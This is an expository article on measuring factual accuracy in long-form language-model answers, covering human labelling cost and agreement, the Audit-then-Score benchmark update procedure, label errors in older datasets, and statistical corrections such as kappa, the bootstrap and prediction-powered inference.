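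Whether a refusal should score zero depends on the prompt. Bang and colleagues call refusals on LongWiki false because each question has an answer in Wikipedia. In their test with invented species, medicines and businesses, refusing is the right response. Llama-3.1-8B treated the invention as real in only 13.2% of those cases, compared with 86.4% for Mistral-7B, which had refused almost nothing on LongWiki. A score that always penalises refusals would favour models that answer almost everything, like Mistral-7B. Reporting the refusal rate beside the score, as Amatya and colleagues also recommend, avoids the need to choose one penalty for both situations.

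The rule for scoring answers without claims gets less attention but can affect the score even more. On a set of general fact-seeking instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out. This implies that only about 13% of its answers contained any claim. Counting answers without claims as zero is more informative here because the prompts asked for facts. It would be a poor choice for short-story requests, where the user may want an answer without verifiable claims.

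## What human labels cost and how reliable they are

Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so wrong labels make the test less accurate. Two people checking a claim in a biography against Wikipedia usually give it the same label. Research reports are much harder to check. When Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check reports in their own fields, they correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

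### How people labelled FActScore's biographies

Min and colleagues chose the 183 subjects of their 2023 biographies by dividing people with Wikipedia pages into 20 groups, based on five levels of fame and four world regions, and drawing evenly from each. A random draw from Wikipedia would have contained far fewer famous people.

InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and freelance annotators revised its lists. The annotators split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Working from a draft saves time, though people may keep claims they would not have written themselves.

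A second group labelled each claim as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. These annotators were freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour. Each job consisted of three biographies of the same person, one each from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, so an annotator could read the Wikipedia article once and use it for all three.

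| Claims in the biographies | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Supported, leaving out irrelevant claims | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The scores are out of date, but the third label, "irrelevant", still matters to anyone who reuses the data. Irrelevant claims stayed in the total, so they lowered a system's score as much as false ones did. For example, when asked about John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in a police drama. PerplexityAI lost the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Leaving out irrelevant claims would raise its precision by 14 points.

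Annotators also used this label for claims that depend on an earlier mistake. One biography wrongly listed a television programme among Ylona Garcia's appearances. The claim that it is a television programme is true but does not belong in her biography.

### Four dollars an answer

Labelling cost about $4 per biography. The three systems wrote roughly 505 biographies containing about 17,000 claims, so the total was about $2,000, or 12 cents a claim. At the wages paid, annotators must have averaged less than half a minute per claim. They could work this fast because the claims were short and most of the evidence was on one page.

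Even at that price, labelling by hand soon becomes too expensive. Min and colleagues estimated that human checking of the 6,500 biographies in their later automatic evaluation would have cost $26,000. At $4 each, checking the 118,785 answers in WildHallucinations would cost about $475,000, and each additional model would add nearly $32,000. With about 27 claims per answer, annotators would have to judge over three million claims.

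The true cost could be lower, because some of the 118,785 answers were refusals, which take seconds to label. It could also be higher, because people would need longer to search the stored evidence, which averages about 70,000 tokens per subject, far more than most Wikipedia biographies.

### What agreement measures

Min and colleagues gave a tenth of the jobs to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The researchers attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were open to debate. For example, one biography stated that the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut for England in March 2018. Wikipedia gave the date in March when he joined the squad and the match in which he first played, but not the date of that match, so the label would depend on how strict the annotator was.

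Another 21% were plain mistakes. One annotator missed that Leach bats left-handed, which appears in a table on the England team's page.

Percentages like these include agreement by luck. If 90% of claims are supported, two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. For N claims and n annotators, let n_ij be the number of annotators who gave claim i the label j, and p_j the share of all labels that were j. Then

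$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

P̄ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and P̄ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Song and colleagues used this measure for VeriScore. Three annotators each gave the same 50 claims one of VeriScore's three original labels. All three agreed on 41 claims (82%), two of the three agreed on seven, and on the last two claims everyone chose a different label. When two out of three agree, one pair in three matches, so

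$$\bar{P} = \frac{41 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{50} \approx 0.87$$

The published kappa is 0.73, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.50. The annotators therefore achieved 73% of the possible improvement over chance, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a common scale.

Min and colleagues did not use kappa, but their figures allow an estimate. If the doubly labelled biographies had the same mix of labels as the rest, kappa was about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. By this estimate, the 88% agreement on PerplexityAI's biographies is no better than VeriScore's 82%.

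Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how often each label occurs. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 120 texts. All three agreed on 99 texts, and the reported kappa is 0.77. That value fits a calculation that labels each choice by whether the chosen list came first or second on the screen. The order was random, so chance agreement was about 50%. If each choice is labelled by method instead, the same data gives a kappa of only 0.13, because the annotators picked VeriScore 93% of the time and would agree on most texts by chance alone. The low value would reflect their clear preference for VeriScore rather than carelessness.

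Annotators disagreed over VeriScore's 50 claims for reasons similar to those in the biographies. Someone misread a name, the claim contained "can" where the evidence contained "could", the claim was long, or the evidence supported it only indirectly. These problems probably affected the study's other 270 claims too, but only one person labelled each of those, so nobody could find mistakes by comparing labels.

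### Why annotators can agree and be wrong

Agreement between annotators can be a poor guide to their accuracy, because they often work from the same evidence and instructions and then tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators who chose between two labels and agreed 87% of the time would each be right about 93% of the time.

VeriScore's annotators judged claims using only the search results they were given. If those results repeated a popular error, all three annotators could correctly conclude that the evidence supported a false claim. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the claims are true. It does show that people interpret search results in much the same way, which is what Song and colleagues needed to test a verifier that uses the same results.

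Annotators who check claims the same way can make the same mistake, even when the evidence is available. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three of the labels were wrong. One of the mislabelled claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper Românul. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper supports this, but its article on Arbore does not. A second annotator who read only the Arbore article would have agreed with the first.

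Suppose two people are each right about 61% of claims. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 52% of claims. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every claim and still be wrong about 39% of them.

Huang and colleagues encountered this problem in a pilot study of research reports. A second annotator whose specialty differed slightly from the first one's often deferred to the first or settled on the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Even the differences between two topics within language-model research were enough to slow annotators down and cause more mistakes. The researchers decided to measure accuracy directly, using claims whose correct labels they already knew.

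### Specialists and hidden test claims

The claims came from "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with references. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check because the evidence may be spread over several papers.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in the areas they would check. The pilot had suggested that more senior researchers often paid less attention to fine details. The students came from control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

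Each student wrote six research questions. An OpenAI system, a Google system and an open-source system answered two each, and the student picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, at three per student, so the results seem to depend on only five people.

The researchers selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those central to the report's argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a full sentence.

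Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden test claims. The researchers created 120 of these by adding an error to a sentence from a report. They based the errors on mistakes that real systems had made:

- One altered sentence swapped two studies of antibiotic resistance, so that each received credit for the other's finding.
- Another changed the frequency of resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
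- A third turned "among the factors" that predict listening scores in language learners into "the primary factor".

The other 23 hidden claims were true statements with a narrow scope and a clear source. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported them. The students knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to earn their full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour. When the researchers later revealed the test claims, the students accepted all but one of the intended answers (99.3%).

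An accuracy of 60.8% corresponds to 87 correct verdicts out of 143. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the students must have accepted many of the altered sentences. They caught between 53% and 73% of them, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

The 39% error rate may not apply to the students' ordinary labels, because only 27% of the unaltered claims in the test set were unsupported, compared with 84% of the hidden ones. If the students recognised every true claim and caught 53% of the errors, they would be right about 87% of the unaltered claims. If they recognised only 60% of the true claims, that figure would fall to about 60%. The published accuracy combines true and altered claims, so we can't tell from it which estimate is closer.

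Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In two of the three published examples, the altered sentence lacks the web link that followed the original. A missing link makes a claim harder to check, but it could also make labelers suspicious.

Even on the most generous reading, well-paid specialists missed more than a quarter of the errors in reports they had chosen themselves. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only five specialists, but a single expert's labels are clearly a poor standard for this kind of text.

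### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues responded by letting the labels change. In their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, version t of the benchmark stores four things for each claim:

$$B_t = \{(c_i,\, d_i,\, y_i^{(t)},\, \rho_i^{(t)})\}$$

Here c is the claim, d the report it came from, y the current label and ρ the written reason for that label. An update has five steps:

1. A new verifier, the challenger, checks every claim.
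2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares the new reasons with the old ones and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce the next version of the benchmark, B_{t+1}.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

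Under the usual method, a verifier loses a point when it is right and the label is wrong. Here, it can contest the label before it is scored. Because this can change the labels, every score needs a version number, and researchers comparing an old verifier with a new one have to score both against the same version of the labels.

To test the procedure, the researchers had the same students audit three increasingly capable agents. The first was SmolAgents, an existing framework in which one model directs another to search the web. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval. The students did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers told them to expect errors in both the agents' verdicts and their own.

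| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | About 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

By the end, 130 of the 143 hidden claims had the right label. The students must have caught at least 89% of the planted errors by then, up from at most 73%. The smallest gain, 4.9 points, came in the last round. Its 95% confidence interval, which allows for differences between reports, ran from 1.4 to 7.9 points, so a few unusual reports are unlikely to explain the gain.

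### How experts responded to an agent

Huang and colleagues compared the student's first verdict on each hidden claim with the agent's verdict and the student's final one, to check whether the students had improved simply by copying the agents.

| Student at first | Agent | Student after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
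| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

No claims followed the other two possible paths. The rows that end with the right answer add up to about 80%, which is the accuracy after round 1, so the table appears to describe only the audit of SmolAgents.

In that round, the agent was right about 73% of the claims, the students had been right about 61%, and together they reached 80%. When the agent was right and the student wrong, the student accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases. When the agent was wrong and the student right, the student kept their answer in 19 of 23. This is good evidence that the students weighed the arguments, since copying the agent every time would have given them only 73%.

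On 16 claims, both were wrong, and none of those labels improved. The procedure can't find such errors, because an audit starts only when the challenger disagrees with the label. An error that the experts and every agent share will stay in the benchmark, just as an error would if two annotators both made it.

Rechecking the labels could also have raised accuracy without any agent. Huang and colleagues report no comparison in which students rechecked their own labels alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the agents' evidence. Accuracy kept rising in later rounds as the agents got better, which suggests that the evidence mattered, but practice could also have contributed.

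The researchers also used agents instead of students as auditors. Each of the three agents audited the other two, and the audited labels were always more accurate than the challenger's own verdicts. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgement does. If so, further progress will depend on verifiers that find new evidence.

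### The price of 944 claims

DeepFact-Bench, the resulting benchmark, has 944 claims from 20 reports, including the 621 test claims. The researchers' in-house annotators checked the other 323, which come from computer science reports. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. At $30 an hour, it would cost at least $12,000, or about $13 per claim, roughly a hundred times the price of labelling a claim in a FActScore biography. In FACTORY's study, people checked sentences against the open web in about 12 minutes each, an effort between the other two.

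The three audit rounds together took about half as long as the first labelling, partly because fewer claims needed work each time. The average time per claim also fell, and by the last two rounds it was less than a third of the initial figure. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fewer conflicts and to the students' growing familiarity with the reports, but greater trust in the agents would also have reduced the time.

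Auditing fewer disagreements would save more. The researchers replayed the process with random samples of the disputed claims and left the other labels unchanged.

| Disagreements audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| All | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Reviewing three quarters of the disagreements gives almost the same final accuracy as reviewing all of them. A team with a small budget could therefore skip some audits, provided it runs several rounds.

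### Whether the labels drift towards the agents

People who repeatedly read an agent's arguments may begin to share its standards. The benchmark would then favour verifiers that search and reason as the agent does. DeepFact-Eval would gain the most because it was the challenger in two of the three rounds.

The hidden claims offer some protection, because if students had started accepting whatever the agents wrote, they could not have become more accurate than the agents on these claims. But most hidden claims contain a definite error, while many ordinary claims are a matter of degree. For example, one report contains the claim that reinforcement learning is "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The label is "inconclusive", because recent reviews describe the method as promising but do not establish that it is the best. A more lenient agent could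 persuade auditors to accept many sentences like this one without changing their accuracy on the hidden claims.

About a month after the last round, the students relabelled the ordinary claims and matched 92.7% of their earlier decisions. They could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons as they worked. Their judgements were stable, but this doesn't rule out drift, since the same arguments may have persuaded them both times.

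Huang and colleagues recognise the danger. They plan to use mainly agents as auditors from now on, and to bring experts back whenever the accumulated changes affect more than 5% of the labels. They will also keep using hidden claims to detect any decline. The current hidden claims are less useful now that the students have seen the answers, so expert audits by the same people would need new ones.

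The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if both a student and an agent auditor agreed. Accuracy after the second round rose from 86% to 88%, but final accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.2%. The rule blocked some good changes as well as some bad ones. It would do little to prevent drift, since the second vote also comes from an agent.

### Errors in older labels

Experts also leave errors in other test sets when they label each claim only once and their labels go unchallenged. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from many of the labels in three older datasets, and Huang and colleagues had people review the claims where they differed.

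SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts of papers. The verdicts of DeepFact-Eval, a fact-checking agent, differed from 29 of 188 SciFact labels. In 12 of these cases, including a claim about the gene CHEK2, the abstract did not justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's reasoning with the agent's without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's reasoning in six cases and the agent's in four, and could not decide in seven.

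The agent's estimated accuracy of 94.7% depends on two generous assumptions. The estimate counts all 12 mismatched labels in the agent's favour, although a label can be correct even if the abstract beside it is poor evidence. It also assumes that 40% of the undecided cases would have been decided in the agent's favour. The results show more firmly that at least 6% of the labels did not follow from their own evidence.

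Labels can also go out of date. According to SciFact, medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. That matched a large study from 2011, but research from 2024 with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The two studies measured somewhat different outcomes, so the old label may still be defensible, but an annotator today would have good reason to hesitate before assigning it.

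DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 sampled labels in Factcheck-Bench. This time the researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves, without seeing the labels or the agent's verdicts, and concluded that 32 probably came from problems with the labels. That would put the agent's accuracy at 98%, but the paper estimates 93.0%, which would mean that only 22 came from label problems. Either 11% or 16% of the sampled labels were therefore doubtful, depending on which figure is right.

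Some of the human labels were wrong. For example, the dataset rejects the true claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other claims have no clear answer. "Lawson was first established in 1975" is true of the Japanese convenience store company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939. Whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable" is a matter of opinion.

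The disagreement was greatest on ExpertQA, where specialists had rated sentences from answers to their own questions. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, though 14 of those sentences were not factual claims (one suggested that the user narrow down the question). Experts then relabelled 30 of the remaining cases without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28. They could use language models, which may have steered some of them towards its answer, but such high agreement is hard to explain unless many of the original labels were wrong.

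ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench don't include the annotators' reasons, so a later reviewer cannot tell whether a strange label is a mistake or reflects evidence they missed. Storing a reason with each label, as DeepFact-Bench does, is useful even for researchers who never plan to update their labels. Seo and colleagues reviewed 14 other datasets and found that about 16% of labels were wrong or ambiguous, which suggests that labelling problems are widespread.

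### What professional fact-checkers can cover

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a 2026 project that relies on human judgement throughout. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day and applies the editorial standards it uses for politicians and the media.

Full Fact published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, fact-checkers and data scientists collected chatbots' answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They wrote benchmark answers and labelled the replies by hand, judging whether each was accurate, current, open about its sources and uncertainty, consistent from day to day, and balanced on matters important to democracy.

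Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and one failed to produce a coherent answer.

A claim-by-claim check could easily miss the mistake about the four nations. A verifier that finds an official page with the English rule may accept the claim, even though it would mislead a reader in Scotland. A fact-checker who has prepared a model answer knows which exceptions a response should mention.

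Full Fact's project has this depth but covers few topics. WildHallucinations has 360 times as many subjects as Full Fact has questions. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but repeating a question shows how stable the answers are, not how well a chatbot does on other topics. The project is therefore better suited to identifying kinds of failure than to estimating a general error rate.

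A study can cover more languages and countries when more organisations take part. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages across 18 countries, assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content in every language and country. With that many teams, the researchers also have to make sure that journalists in different countries would label the same answer the same way.

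## How checking errors distort the scores, and how to correct them

Even a small set of human labels can correct a verifier's scores, as well as test the verifier. Suppose a verifier marks 80% of a model's claims as supported. People recheck a sample and find that 95% of the "supported" verdicts are right and 30% of the "unsupported" ones are wrong. The corrected share of supported claims is then 95% of 80% plus 30% of 20%, or 82%.

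In general, let q be the measured share of supported claims, a the share of "supported" verdicts that are right, and b the share of "unsupported" verdicts that are wrong. Then

$$\text{true share} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

"True" here refers to the verdict that a careful person would reach.

### Correcting the WildHallucinations scores

For WildHallucinations, b is 19.44% for GPT-4o and 26.67% for Llama-3-70B, and a is unknown because the audit covered only rejected claims. If every acceptance was right (a = 1), the corrected scores are

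$$\text{GPT-4o: } 0.9233 + 0.0767 \times 0.1944 = 93.8\%$$

$$\text{Llama-3-70B: } 0.8704 + 0.1296 \times 0.2667 = 90.5\%$$

The gap between the two models shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.3. Whether the mistakes affect all models about equally, as Zhao and colleagues argued, depends on which error rate the models share.

| Assumption, with a = 1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.3% | 87.0% | 5.3 |
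| The verifier wrongly rejects the same share of each model's supported claims | 93.8% | 88.4% | 5.4 |
| The same share of each model's rejections is wrong | 93.8% | 89.6% | 4.3 |
| Each model has the error rate from its own audit | 93.8% | 90.5% | 3.3 |

The argument holds in the second row but not in the third, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues measured. Their figures imply that the verifier wrongly rejected 1.6% of GPT-4o's supported claims and 3.8% of Llama-3-70B's. The audit was small, so this difference may be due to chance.

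The unknown a affects the scores more than the gap between them. If just 1.6% of GPT-4o's accepted claims were unsupported, they would cancel its correction. If a were 97% for both models, GPT-4o would fall to 91.1% and Llama-3-70B would rise to 87.9%, leaving a gap of about 3.2 points.

Wrong acceptances matter most when a model scores close to 100%. OpenAI reported that 0.7% of GPT-5-thinking's claims on LongFact were wrong when the model could browse. If 2% of the claims the grader accepted were also wrong, the real error rate would be at least 2%, nearly three times the reported rate. An audit of only the rejected claims would miss these errors.

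*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automatic judge of transaction agents reported no failures in one batch. The judge recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns, so this result was weak evidence that the batch had no failures. When a judge reports a failure rate of zero, no formula can recover the real rate without human labels.

### An audit of 300 VeriScore verdicts

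Amatya and colleagues checked both kinds of verdict. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models they compared. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not settle it.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
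| VeriScore and the first annotator | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 84% | 0.65 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two labellers. The first two rows make the fairer comparison, and in them VeriScore did about as well as a second person. In the last row, VeriScore's agreement with the consensus is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but the consensus leaves out every claim on which they differed, and those were probably the hardest.

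The annotators agreed on the labels of 203 claims. Among these, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These rates imply roughly 4 wrong acceptances and 28 wrong rejections, so VeriScore's main fault is that it rejects too many claims.

The untrained model in this study had a measured precision of 35% on biographies. With a = 0.97 and b = 0.35, the formula gives

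$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 57\%$$

This is an illustration and not a new estimate of the model's precision, for several reasons:

- The 35% is an average over biographies, whereas the formula applies to a pool of claims. In the pool, 12.0 of every 27.6 claims had support, or 43%, and the formula turns that into 62%. *Catching One in Five* warns against this kind of mismatch between the unit of the score and the unit of the error rates.
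- The audit covered six models and two kinds of prompt. Amatya and colleagues also balanced the sample between relevant and irrelevant claims, which are not equally common in ordinary answers.
- The error rates exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed.
- With about 81 rejections to go on, b could easily be 25% or 45%. The corrected score would then be anywhere from 50% to 63%.

The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate.

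The same arithmetic would raise the model's score against Wikipedia from 14% to about 30%, since 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections were right in that check. So wrong verdicts don't seem to explain the difference between the scores against Wikipedia and against web evidence.

The annotators also reviewed the program that filters out irrelevant claims. Where they agreed, the program had correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The 4 to 15 points by which filtering lowered precision are therefore an upper limit.

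### Mistakes that cancel in an average

Whether wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average depends on how good the model is. Let θ be the true share of supported claims, s the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts (its sensitivity), and r the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (its specificity). The measured score is

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-r)$$

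Take a verifier that accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. For this verifier, q = 0.2 + 0.7θ.

| True share of supported claims | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 40% | 48% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |

The verifier's mistakes cancel out only for a model whose true share of supported claims is about two thirds. It overrates models below that level and underrates models above it, so a real gap of 50 points shrinks to 35. FActScore's LLaMA combination fits this pattern, since its score was almost exact for ChatGPT's biographies but too low for PerplexityAI's, which were more accurate. WildHallucinations may be an exception, because its verifier seems to have underrated the weaker model more than the stronger one.

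### Changing the judge

Amatya and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge of short answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, up to a third of the labels changed, but the six models' accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points. Some changes cancelled each other out, and others may have been between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

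| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy, GPT-4o as judge | TruthfulQA accuracy, gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

When the judge changed, FLAME replaced FactAlign in first place, but the top models' scores were too close for this to mean much. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH appeared under both judges. Models therefore need to be compared using the same judge, and small leads may disappear under a different one.

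On SimpleQA, where the questions leave a judge little to interpret, changing the judge moved no model's accuracy by more than half a point. Checking a claim against search results usually takes more interpretation, so the choice of judge may matter more for long answers.

### Small errors in all-or-nothing scores

Wrong rejections compound in the strict score of WildHallucinations, as they do when a sentence passes only if all its claims do. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 1.5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent. An answer with 27 claims, all of them supported, passes with probability

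$$0.985^{27} \approx 0.665$$

A third of perfect answers would fail. The same mistakes would lower the ordinary precision of these answers by only 1.5 points.

Checking errors lower the strict score more for longer answers. In WildHallucinations, GPT-3.5 averaged about 22 claims per answer and Sonar-Large about 41. If both models wrote only fully correct answers of those lengths, this verifier would give GPT-3.5 a strict score of 72% and Sonar-Large 54%.

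Wrong acceptances rarely offset this. If the verifier accepts 10% of unsupported claims, an answer with one unsupported claim passes at most 10% of the time, and an answer with two passes at most 1% of the time. Errors that cancel out in an average can therefore still leave a strict score much too low.

The WildHallucinations audit suggests how large the effect might be. If its verifier rejected 1.6% of GPT-4o's supported claims and 3.8% of Llama-3-70B's, about 35% of GPT-4o's flawless answers and 69% of Llama's would fail. These estimates are probably high, because wrong rejections are likely to cluster in answers about subjects with poor web pages, so more of the other flawless answers would pass. Even so, verifier errors could account for most of a gap between two models' strict scores.

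### Why uncertainty depends on the number of prompts

Clustering also makes a score less precise. A benchmark with 500 answers of 27 claims each has 13,500 verdicts, but they are not independent, because claims in one answer share a subject and often the same evidence. If a search for evidence about the subject of a biography returns pages about a different person with the same name, most of the claims in that biography will fail together.

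Survey statisticians handle this with a correction for clusters. If each answer has m claims and the verdicts within an answer have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth

$$\frac{\text{number of claims}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent claims. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 13,500 verdicts are worth 3,750. For a score of 90%, the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±0.5 points to ±1.0.

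The bootstrap is a simpler method that needs no estimate of ρ. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the score from all the claims in the answers to those prompts. It repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores form the confidence interval. To compare two models, the program keeps both answers to each prompt together, since an obscure subject tends to lower both scores. Amatya and colleagues tested differences in long-form scores this way with 10,000 draws.

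The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 other pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each bootstrap round, the researchers resampled the 82 papers instead of single pairs and drew new values for the judge's two error rates. The final interval therefore covers uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates.

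Audits have the same problem, since labels for claims from the same answer or about the same entity can be correlated. Amatya and colleagues took at most one claim from any answer, so each label adds nearly independent information. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every rejected claim for 50 entities, so their sample provides less information than the same number of independent claims would.

When an audit compares models, it also helps to give them all the same prompts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit of 900 answers, made up of three models' answers to the same 300 questions. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on one of the three question sets and about 30% on the other two, so the overall rate depends on how many questions come from each set. The researchers present the audit as a way to compare sources of labels, not as an estimate of how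 often models hallucinate.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Correcting a score and calculating its uncertainty can be done together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list ratings of factuality among its uses. For a long-form benchmark, the steps would be:

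1. Draw n prompts at random and have people check the model's answers. Let Y be the human score of an answer.
2. Run the verifier on the same answers. Let f be its score for an answer.
3. Average the differences f − Y. This shows how far the verifier is off, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the rectifier.
4. Run the verifier on the answers to N other prompts and average the scores.
5. Subtract the rectifier from that average.

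As a formula, with X for the answers that people checked and X̃ for the others,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the first variance is that of the verifier's errors and the second that of its scores.

Suppose people check 100 answers and find an average precision of 85%, while the verifier gives the same answers an average of 79%. The rectifier is the verifier's average minus the human average, or −6 points. If the verifier's average on 1,000 other answers is 80%, subtracting the rectifier gives a corrected score of 86%. If the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points across answers, and the human and verifier scores each have one of 15, the corrected score has an interval of ±2.2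 points. The 100 human scores alone would give ±2.9 points, and it would take about 184 human-checked answers to reach ±2.2 without the verifier.

The method makes no assumption about why the verifier is wrong, so it corrects for both missed and misjudged evidence. It also corrects for errors in splitting answers into claims if people write their own lists of claims. Each answer contributes a single number, so the confidence interval already accounts for correlation between claims from the same answer.

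A poor verifier can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automatic scores a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here Ȳ is the average human score, and the two other averages are the verifier's scores on the N unchecked and the n checked answers. With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human scores. The program chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. If N is very large, the best λ cuts the number of human labels needed by 64% when the human and automatic scores have a correlation of 0.8, but by only 25% when the correlation is 0.5.

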